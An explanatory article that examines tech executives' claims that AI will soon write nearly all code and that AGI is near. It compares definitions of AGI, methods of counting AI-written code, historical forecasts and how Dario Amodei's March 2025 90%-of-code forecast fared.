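# Industry Claims That AI Will Soon Write Nearly All Code and That AGI Is Near

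## What the two claims say and how they can be checked

Since about 2023, the leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have repeatedly made two claims. One is that AI will soon write almost all computer code. The other is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, is a few years away or already here. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, told reporters at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra, "Welcome to the AGI era", according to the Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

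The same people tend to make both claims, and they have reasons for linking them. Programming is among the kinds of work at which AI has improved fastest; Amodei called it "one area where AI is making the most progress". A computer can also check the work by running a program against a set of tests. In SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for coding models, the model receives a real bug report and has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years.

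The other reason is that AI companies build AI largely by writing software. Anthropic divides the making of a new model into engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). A model that takes over the engineering shortens the wait for its successor, which may then take over some of the research. The end point, where AI designs and builds better AI by itself, is called recursive self-improvement. Whether good coding leads there depends mostly on the research. Anthropic concedes that its models still lag far behind people in choosing goals, but argues that most progress in AI comes from patient trial and error, which the models already do well. That argument is plausible but unproven, so a company could be right about code and wrong about AGI.

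### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Indian newspaper Business Standard splits this into two conditions, that the system must be capable across many kinds of work and that it must do that work without a person directing every step. The charter gives no way to measure "most" work, which could mean most occupations, hours or wages, and it is unclear whether nursing and bricklaying count.

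Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard for AGI. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he defined it as a system with every cognitive capability that humans have, "and I mean all". The system would have to be able to propose a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or found a new genre of art. Solving a hard mathematical problem would not be enough. It would also need the kind of physical intelligence that athletes show. He thought such a system was five to ten years away. When Kantrowitz objected that this sounded like superintelligence, Hassabis replied that these abilities are within the human range because individual people have done these things, however rarely. A month later, he said that his definition had never changed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind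 CEO* (2026).

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use everything a person working remotely can, from a keyboard to video, and can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment or robots through a computer. Millions of copies can run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

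When two executives give different dates for AGI, the gap may come partly from how they define it rather than from disagreement about how fast AI is improving. A system that met all of Amodei's conditions but moved a robot arm less deftly than a child moves a hand would be powerful AI by his definition but not AGI by Hassabis's. A system that did bookkeeping, customer support, routine programming and most other paid work better than the people now employed to do it, but could not match a leading scientist in any field, would arguably be AGI under OpenAI's charter but would not meet either of the other two definitions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before Brockman announced the era of AGI.

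### Four ways to count AI-written code

The claim about code comes with a percentage, which should make it easier to check than the claim about AGI, but companies have used several denominators to calculate such percentages.

The oldest method counts accepted autocomplete. As a programmer types, the editor suggests the next few words or lines, and the programmer either accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. Google engineers Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) reported in *AI in software engineering at Google* that AI completed 50% of code characters by this measure. They divided accepted characters by the sum of accepted and typed characters, excluding copied and pasted text.

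Leaving out pasted text raises AI's measured share a great deal. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share at Google over the same four weeks of March 2025 was 70.6% without pasted text in the denominator and 28.7% with it, though the second figure still excludes very long pastes. Together the two figures imply that of every 100 characters, about 29 came from AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. On the earlier method, AI's share rose from 50% in 2024 to about 70% in 2025, but comparing the 50% with the 28.7% would make it seem to have fallen. The formula also counts characters when the programmer accepts them, even if the programmer deletes them a minute later. Tabachnyk and colleagues call the share a "proxy" for productivity, and measure productivity separately.

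A stricter method counts only lines in merged code, which is code that a team has accepted into its shared codebase. Anthropic's figure for May 2026, more than 80%, uses this method. The method depends on records of who or what wrote each line. Anthropic considers its figure conservative because its records have gaps and because other automatic tools, rather than people, produced some of the lines not credited to Claude.

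A third unit is the pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before merging it. Google's near equivalent is the change list. Counting pull requests comes closer to counting pieces of finished work, but a corrected typo and a new feature of 2,000 lines each count as one. A rise in their number also doesn't show who wrote the code in them. For example, *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, a 2026 analysis of pull requests in two open-source projects, cites earlier work in which access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, raised weekly pull requests at Microsoft by 12.9% to 21.8%. AI's share of the code can't be calculated from that increase.

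The widest count includes all code that anyone runs, even scripts used once and thrown away. It tends to give AI the highest share and is the hardest to measure. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) estimated that AI wrote something like 50% of the company's merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful. The estimate came from outside the company and drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. Anthropic later made the same distinction, saying that its leaders' public estimates of "90% or more" include scripts and experimental code, while its figure of more than 80% does not.

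The wide count can mislead because AI's share can rise without the programmer writing any less code. For example, a programmer might normally write 1,000 lines a week. One week she writes her usual 1,000 lines, and an AI system adds 9,000 lines of throwaway code, such as quick charts, trial versions and scripts that run once. AI has written 90% of that week's code, but if she merges only her own lines, the AI share of merged code is zero. In another week, AI writes 900 of the usual 1,000 lines, so its share is again 90%, but this time she writes only 100 lines herself.

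Redwood Research argues that AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort, which raises AI's share of code but raises output only slightly. A reader of the post objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of the code they merge, so the effect on merged code should be small. This objection is somewhat persuasive for throwaway scripts, but less so for useful, minor work. Anthropic reports that its staff now use Claude to build exploratory tools and do long-postponed clean-up that nobody would otherwise have done. Such code can be good and get merged without replacing any work people did before.

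### From the share of code to the speed of work

A separate calculation shows how much faster a programmer becomes when AI speeds up the writing. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let f be the part of it spent writing code. If AI makes the writing s times faster, that part shrinks to f/s, while the rest, 1 − f, takes as long as before. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

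Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With f = 0.3 and writing ten times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37. If writing took no time at all, f/s would be zero and the factor would be 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. No coding model can exceed that limit while the other 70% of the job stays the same. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design with f = 0.2. It finds that writing 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235, against a maximum of 1.25.

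The result therefore depends on f, and estimates of f vary widely. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about how they had spent the previous week. Coding took about 11% of their time, meetings and other communication 12%, debugging 9% and code review 5%. These figures are developers' own estimates from one company, and only 8% of those invited replied. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects other surveys that put active coding at up to 16%, but the figure exceeds 60% when "coding" includes related work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

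| Part of working time spent writing code (f) | Speed-up if writing is 10 times faster | Speed-up if writing is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (Microsoft survey, coding in the narrow sense) | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.30 (the example above) | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.60 (coding in the broad sense) | 2.17 | 2.50 |

These numbers help assess a dispute in the comments under the Redwood Research post. The post's guess was that 90% AI-written code at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive. The reader who objected would have been surprised by less than a fourfold gain. By the formula, a fourfold gain requires AI to speed up at least three quarters of all working time, which is more than even the broad sense of coding is known to cover. The reader could still be right, but only if AI was also taking over a good part of design, testing and review.

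The formula assumes that the time spent on other work stays the same, but in practice AI can reduce or increase it. AI agents now debug and test as well as write code, so more of the job speeds up. For this reason, *Between Spark and Silicon* uses the equation to argue against a faulty extrapolation, not against large gains from AI. But more code also means more to check. A developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing an AI-written change by hand usually took three to four times as long as generating it, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck in its own work. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) cites a large company where output and reviewers' workload both doubled. In the example with f = 0.3, if writing code takes no time but adds checking equal to a tenth of the original job, the speed-up drops from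 1.43 to 1 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 1.25. If the extra checking reaches three tenths, there is no speed-up.

### What a forecast has to state

Outsiders could check a forecast like this invented one: "In 2027, AI will write at least 90% of the lines merged at the ten largest American software companies, according to the companies' own records; probability 60%." It has a scope, a measure, a date and a probability, each of which prevents a dispute that would otherwise start when the date arrives.

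If a forecast doesn't specify its scope, one company where AI writes 90% of the code might seem to confirm it for the whole world. Redwood Research judged Amodei's forecast as applying only to Anthropic, and called this the charitable reading because the forecast looked substantially worse when applied to all professional programmers. If the measure isn't specified, the forecaster can decide later whether to count merged lines, accepted characters or throwaway scripts. A forecast without a date can never be proven wrong. For AGI, the measure is the hard part to specify, because someone has to turn phrases like "most economically valuable work" or "all cognitive capabilities" into tests.

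Executives omit the probability more often than any other part of a forecast, so readers have to judge confidence from the verb. A forecast that something "will" happen is wrong if it doesn't, while a forecast that it "may" happen remains true either way. Amodei used both verbs in the same remarks in March 2025. He said "I think we'll be there" in three to six months on 90% of code, and that in twelve months "we may be" there on essentially all code. Reporting the second remark as a promise misrepresents him, as does defending the first as a mere possibility. At the same event he gave a more useful indication of confidence, "maybe 70 or 80 percent", for a broader forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years.

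Forecasters who disagree can be compared fairly if they give numerical probabilities. Suppose one gives an event a 65% chance, another gives it 20%, and it does not happen. The first gave the actual outcome a 35% chance and the second gave it 80%, so the second did better by a factor of about 2.3. One result proves little, since events with a 65% chance fail to happen about a third of the time. Over a dozen forecasts the factors multiply, and habitual overconfidence becomes easy to see.

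## Forecasts made before 2025

Predictions that computers would soon program themselves are nearly as old as programming languages. In the early 1950s, people wrote programs as numeric instructions for a particular machine, or in a shorthand for those instructions called assembly language. Engineers used the phrase "automatic programming" for any tool that took over part of this labour. John Backus led the IBM team that built Fortran, one of the first widely used programming languages. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalled that for some people the phrase meant only replacing numeric codes with memorable abbreviations, and for others only fetching ready-made routines from a library. Promoters nevertheless credited their systems with "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user". The systems were hard to use and slowed the computer by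 a factor of five or ten, which helped convince programmers that no machine could write an efficient program.

IBM had a financial reason to try anyway. Backus estimated that a computer centre spent at least as much on its programmers as on the computer, and that debugging used a quarter to a half of the computer's time. If the two costs were equal and debugging took half the computer's time, programming and debugging would account for three quarters of the total. IBM (1954) announced that Fortran, written for its next large computer, the 704, would accept a problem in mathematical notation and "produce automatically a high speed 704 program". *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) described the hope that the 704 could "code problems for itself" as well as human coders did, but without their errors.

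By the standards of 1954, Fortran came close to automatic programming. A scientist could write a formula almost as it would appear in a textbook, and the compiler, the program that translates Fortran into machine instructions, worked out where to store each number and how to repeat a step. The scientist still had to choose the formulas and put them in order. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) still presented Fortran under that name. Today, writing the formulas counts as programming. The word now refers to the work that the tool left to people, which is one reason forecasts of automatic programming are hard to score.

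### Tools for people who could not program

Designers of later tools wanted people with little or no training to do programmers' work. The committee that designed COBOL in 1959 and 1960 based it on English for this reason, according to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a blog post by a computer science teacher, but managers never took to writing it. In 1981 James Martin, a prolific writer on computing, published *Application Development Without Programmers*, a book about languages in which users state the result they want, such as a list of every customer who owes more than £100, and leave the steps to the machine. His preface, quoted in the blog post *Application development without programmers* (2025), was milder than his title, predicting "a major change" for data-processing staff and resistance from programmers. The lasting products of this period include spreadsheets,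 report builders and the database language SQL, and many people who use them would not call themselves programmers.

Also in 1981, David James and Scotty Bambury, two businessmen in the west of England, announced a program called The Last One. James meant it to be the last program a human would need to write. Tebbutt (1981) described it in a computer magazine article, *The Last One*. The user described the data files, built a rough flowchart by picking actions from menus, and then answered questions about the gaps, such as which field to search or what sum to calculate. The Last One generated two versions of the requested program in BASIC, tested them against each other and saved the better one. Most of the programs that Tebbutt saw had 100 to 200 lines and took five or six minutes to produce. He called them "absolutely bug free", but noted that a program could still fail because of a logical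 fault in the user's design. The Last One turned out to be useful mainly for business applications.

Tebbutt himself predicted that anyone who only turned designs into code would have to change jobs, but that cheap software would bring in so many new computer users that prospects for people in data processing would improve. The American employment figures in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* fit this well. In the official classification, computer programmers write code to somebody else's design, while software developers also work out what to build. In 2000, there were about 700,000 of each. By 2019, the number of programmers had fallen to 425,000 and the number of developers had risen to 1.71 million, so the combined total had grown from about 1.4 million to 2.1 million.

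The amount of programming work is the number of hours each program takes multiplied by the number of programs people want. If a tool cuts the hours to a third, the work shrinks unless people want at least three times as many programs. People did want many more, largely because computers became far cheaper and then because of the internet, so the tools were only part of the cause. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* gives another reason the work grew. Ready-made web services let a small business take payments with hardly any programming, but companies also switched from selling software that they updated every couple of years to running services that needed constant work.

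*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* concludes that every tool automated a chore and left people to decide exactly what a program should do, and it predicts that AI will follow the same pattern. The history only partly supports this prediction, because the earlier tools needed a complete design from the user, which guaranteed work for anyone who could supply one. A language model can fill the gaps in a vague request with its own guesses. If those guesses are good enough often enough, the pattern could end.

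### Early dates for human-level AI

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made forecasts about both programming and general intelligence. His most famous forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early forecasts in their original context for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced it to a 1960 essay, though writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book.

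In the essay, Simon began that sentence with "Technologically" and then turned to economics. He argued that even if machines could do everything, people would keep the jobs in which the machines' advantage was smallest. His examples were operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of unstructured problem solving, and services that depend on meeting people face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the essay, which looked ahead to 1985, held up remarkably well as an account of how people and machines would divide the work. So Simon was not forecasting mass unemployment, although the quotation alone suggests he was. But his technical claim was wrong, because no machine of the 1980s came close to doing all the work a person could do.

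In *Learn the Language of Software*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng quotes Simon as writing that it was "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become all-powerful. Simon's reason was that computers would increasingly program themselves. The quoted sentence gives no date for either outcome. Ng responds that programming became easier in the 1960s, when keyboards and terminals replaced punched cards, which made it a better time to start programming.

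Another famous forecast may not be genuine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Darrach wrote that many of Minsky's colleagues thought 15 years more realistic. Muehlhauser lists reasons to doubt the Minsky quotation. Minsky denied the words as soon as he saw them in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later still called the quotation "made up". One of the robot's builders complained that other quotations were imaginary too. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months with the right equipment, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

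Minsky made a similar forecast in his own 1967 book, so the dispute matters less. He wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Darrach's article also contains an early version of the claim about code. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who was working on a program that wrote chemistry programs, was reportedly convinced that computers would be able to write programs for any field "in the reasonably near future". This is Darrach's paraphrase, so it needs the same caution.

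In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good described what people now call recursive self-improvement, and in 1962 he guessed that it would happen in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his date back by sixteen years and expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

Others in the field were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

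### Armstrong and Sotala's database

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the middle of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% probability.

Forecasts often differed by fifty years, but many put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found this in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had much the same distribution. A cynical explanation is that researchers choose a date about 20 years away because it is near enough to make their work seem important but too distant for them to be embarrassed if they are wrong.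 Armstrong and Sotala also rejected the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They argued that experts should not be expected to forecast human-level AI well. Experts develop good judgement when they soon find out whether they were right, as chess players do. Someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to find out.

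The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. His new figures use a wider window, from 10 to 25 years.

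| Forecaster's field | AI expected in 10 to 25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI research | 54% | 8% |
| AI research | 27% | 23% |
| Futurism | 47% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Still, the bunching held up in every group except "other", but the finding that experts and non-experts think alike did not hold up. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. This may be because working on AGI makes people optimistic, or because optimists are more likely to choose the work. Either way, one would expect the head of a company founded to build AGI to give an earlier date than a typical AI researcher, whatever the evidence at the time.

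The 95 predictions are also a flawed sample of opinion. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three small groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. But the database seems to count the 1972 survey of 67 scientists as a single prediction. The bunching could therefore reflect what a few groups of friends and colleagues believed.

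### Statements from 2022 to 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, forecasters began naming much closer dates, often two to five years away, and many of them were selling AI. The cynical explanation for 20-year dates doesn't fit these forecasts, because a chief executive who names a date two years away will probably still be in the job when it arrives.

Matt Welsh, a former Harvard professor who was running an AI start-up, published an essay, "The End of Programming", in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in January 2023. He wrote that the conventional idea of writing programs was "headed for extinction", except in very specialised applications. In an extract on Slashdot, he argued that "the vast majority of Classical CS becomes irrelevant" once people teach machines by example instead of programming them. He thought that in most cases a trained AI system would replace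 the code rather than write it, but he set no deadline.

Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, a company best known for generating images, said on a podcast in mid-2023 that there would be no programmers in five years, or by mid-2028. Weeks later he told investors that most outsourced programmers in India could lose their jobs within a year or two, while French companies would never fire their developers. His second forecast was more careful because it took into account employment law as well as technology.

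Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, spoke at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. He said that for 10 or 15 years people on such stages had told parents that their children must learn to program, and that the truth was almost exactly the opposite. "It is our job to create computing technology such that nobody has to program," he said. Huang was describing an aim, similar to that of COBOL's designers, though news reports often turned it into a prediction that programming would die out. He added that everybody in the world was now a programmer, because people could give a computer instructions in ordinary language.

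A month later, at Stanford University, Huang said he expected AGI within five years if it meant passing every test that people take. On other definitions, he thought it could take much longer, because engineers need a defined goal and scientists do not agree on how human minds work.

In June 2024, shortly after becoming head of Amazon's cloud business, Matt Garman told staff "it's possible that most developers are not coding" in 24 months "or some amount of time". He added that he couldn't predict exactly when. Business Insider published parts of a leaked recording that August, and headlines tended to omit his hedges. Garman argued that coding is only the language people use to talk to computers, and that developers would spend more time working out what customers need. Because of the hedges, his forecast remained open after the 24 months ended in June 2026.

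The statements about AGI were also more hedged than their reputation suggests. In a September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", Sam Altman wrote that "it is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", and added that it might take longer. Two thousand days from the essay's publication is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and five thousand is June 2038. Superintelligence is also a higher bar than AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. In October 2024, a Reddit user asked Altman whether AGI needed new hardware, and he replied that OpenAI believed it was "achievable with current hardware". He gave no date, though many people read the reply as a forecast that AGI was close. Existing chips might be enough even if the necessary ideas take another 20 years. In December he told a New York Times conference that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and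 would matter much less.

In August 2023, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even to someone who talked to it for an hour. That conversational test is much easier to meet than his later definition of powerful AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. He did not say how likely the 2026 date was.

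Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, made more dated forecasts than any of the others.

| When Musk said it | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | Within five years, so by mid-2025 |
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029; he would "be surprised" if it took longer |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | "Probably" 2025 |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | "Probably" 2029 |
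| April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | "Probably next year", or within two years |
| December 2024 | AI that surpasses any single human | "Increasingly likely" by the end of 2025 |

The predictions for 2025 did not come true. In 2020 Musk expected something stronger than AGI within five years, but in 2022 he allowed seven years for AGI itself. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, responded to the 2022 forecast by offering Musk a $100,000 bet. He proposed five tests, and Musk would win if AI passed three of them by 2029. One test required AI to write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language. Musk did not take the bet.

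### What models could do at the time

Most of these people were extrapolating from models that could not yet do much of a programmer's job. The best record of this is SWE-bench, a bug-fixing test that researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere released in October 2023, a few months after Mostaque's five-year forecast for programmers. It had 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and the programmers' own fixes changed about 33 lines on average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, and only about 5% when the researchers told it which files needed changing.

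By August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 problems that remained after OpenAI asked professional developers to remove unclear bug reports and unfair tests from SWE-bench. It scored 16% on the original set, so about half of the 33.2% came from the change of problems. The harness, the software that lets a model search the code and try several fixes, had also improved. Even so, scores on the original problems had risen from 1.96% to 16% in only ten months. In December 2024, OpenAI reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified for o3, a model it had not yet released.

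Models have since come close to the maximum score, and OpenAI stopped using the test in February 2026. The 1.96% was a very poor guide to how well models would fix bugs over the next few years. But a high score would not have proved Mostaque right, because each problem in SWE-bench starts after somebody has noticed and reported the bug, and the project already has tests that show whether a fix works. In ordinary development, programmers often have to find the problem and write the tests themselves. The companies' own use of AI was also more modest than the forecasts. In October 2024, the month Amodei published his essay, Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed.

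## The March 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, five months after Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, it "may" be writing essentially all of it. In a question about jobs, Michael Froman, the Council's president, had asked whether AI would let people do far more than they can now or leave everyone "sitting on their sofa" and living on a state income. Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two and used programming as his example.

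In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei described the work that would remain for people immediately after giving the forecast. A programmer would still have to specify what an app should do, settle the overall design, fit new code to other people's code and judge whether a design was secure. Amodei thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as these tasks remained. He expected AI to take over "all those little islands" eventually, in programming and in every other industry, but he set no date for that. His dates applied only to how much of the code AI would write, and he did not forecast how many programmers employers would need.

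The first deadline therefore fell between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the second on 10 March 2026. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. "The code" sounds like all code, but he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which may refer to Anthropic's own experience. The forecast was bold even for Anthropic alone. The company later disclosed that Claude had written only a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before February 2025, when it released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code.

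Press summaries soon misstated the two forecasts. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) began with a summary saying that "within months, AI will be doing all new coding and programming", which combined the second forecast's percentage with the first's deadline. *I Do Have a Fair Amount of Concern* (Shibu, 2025) kept the dates apart but dropped the hedge and stated that AI "will write" every line of code within the next year. Both articles quoted Amodei's sentence with its "may", so a careful reader could have caught the errors. Anyone who read only the summaries would have expected human programmers to stop writing code by March 2026, and would have blamed Amodei when they didn't.

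### Other coding forecasts of early 2025

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, had made a similar forecast in January. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", according to Fortune (2025). He added that it would be very expensive to run at first. On an earnings call the same month, he said 2025 would be the year when an AI agent had the "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer", though dramatic changes might not come until 2026. He did not say how anyone would recognise such an agent, and the qualifier "sort of" makes his forecast to Rogan imprecise.

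In April, Zuckerberg said of one project that "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" within about a year, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. That month he also forecast that AI would write most code within 12 to 18 months, or by some time between late April and late October 2026. The wording that circulated, "within 12-18 months, most of the code is written by AI", comes from a social-media post that Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* reproduced.

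Engadget accused Zuckerberg of moving the goalposts since January. This is only partly fair, because the two forecasts were about different things. A company could have an AI as good as a mid-level engineer for a year before that AI wrote most of its code. But the January forecast was not very accurate either. In October 2025 one engineer told NPR that coding agents at their worst went into "death spirals", testing and rewriting without getting anywhere. Another, at Amazon, was redoing a project by hand after a senior colleague's AI tools had produced code that didn't work and that nobody understood. These are anecdotes, but a company would not often expect such failures from a good mid-level engineer.

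Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, rejected Amodei's forecast the day after he made it. Krishna thought that "more like 20-30% of the code could get written by AI", because there are as many complicated uses that don't suit automated programming as simple ones that do. He gave no date, so it is unclear whether he meant the next year or a permanent limit.

Press reports paraphrased Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as expecting AI to generate 95% of code within five years. His figure is slightly higher than Amodei's, but he allowed ten times as long to reach it, and his deadline is not until 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, went further than any of them and said that AI would replace most programmers within a year. His forecast, which was about jobs, failed. In the spring of 2026, even Anthropic still had engineers directing and reviewing what Claude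 wrote.

### What had happened by the six-month date

None of the figures that large software companies gave in 2025 came close to 90%. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in the spring that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the company's code. By the summer, according to Goldman (2025) in *The new CEO flex*, Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, was saying that AI did up to 50% of all work in functions such as engineering and customer support. Benioff's figure sounds closer to Amodei's forecast, but it measures work in general, so it can't be compared directly with a share of code. Salesforce's figure for code was about the same as Microsoft's, according to Nolan (2026) in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Nolan also cites a study published in *Science* in January 2026, based on earlier data, that put the AI-written share of Python functions by American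 programmers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, at about 29%, with lower shares in other countries.

In early September 2025, two reporters at The Information asked Claude to grade Amodei's forecast. Claude gave it an F and called it "wildly off the mark". It estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of production code, the code that customers use. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, though the lower range is close to what Microsoft reported. Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of a start-up that makes an AI data analyst, told the reporters he would not be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, which produces what users see and click on. He thought the share was significantly lower for the backend code that runs behind it.

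That month, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic". He complained that people thought his forecast had been proved wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". That range does not settle whether the forecast came true, since people would write three times as much of the code at 70% as at 90%.

In October Amodei went further in a conversation with Benioff at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. He recalled predicting that AI models would write 90% of code in six months, and said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic. "On many teams," Amodei replied, "not uniformly."

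Some reporters missed the correction, which was easy to overlook. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) applied the figure to the whole company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed "many teams" to "most teams". In a company of a hundred teams, thirty would be "many", but "most" would mean at least fifty-one.

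Boris Cherny, who ran the Claude Code team, was more careful in NPR's October report, saying that "most code is written by Claude Code". He would not give a percentage because Anthropic was "still working on the science" needed for a precise figure. If the company did not yet have a number it trusted, Amodei had no firm basis for saying "absolutely true".

### Greenblatt's assessment

A little over seven months after the forecast, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published the most careful check of it. He drew on Amodei's public remarks, an Anthropic employee's claim at a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, and private conversations with other staff. He concluded that the employee's claim was false.

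Greenblatt first limited what should count to the kind of code that Anthropic's employees write or might otherwise have written, measured by what goes into the company's shared codebases. He left out the enormous amount of practice code that models write while Anthropic trains them, and text or exercises that they generate as training material for other models. He probably left out scripts that nobody merges, although he would have liked to include some of them. But he counted work that people would have skipped without AI, as long as it was the kind of work people do. For example, an AI-built web page for viewing an experiment's results would count even if no engineer would have found time to make one.

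He used this measure to estimate that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged lines. Some teams were at around 90%, but he believed they were a minority. He rejected using the wider count, which also includes every useful script, to defend the forecast, because people who talk about how much code an engineer writes don't usually mean scripts that run once. So he thought the forecast was probably false even for Anthropic alone, where it had the best chance of being true.

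One reader doubted that applying the forecast to Anthropic alone was so generous. Building AI is harder than most programming, so if AI wrote 90% of all code, it would probably write less than 90% at Anthropic. That is reasonable in the abstract, but Anthropic also has easy access to its own models and strong reasons to use them. The figures from Microsoft and Salesforce suggest that these advantages mattered more than the difficulty of the work.

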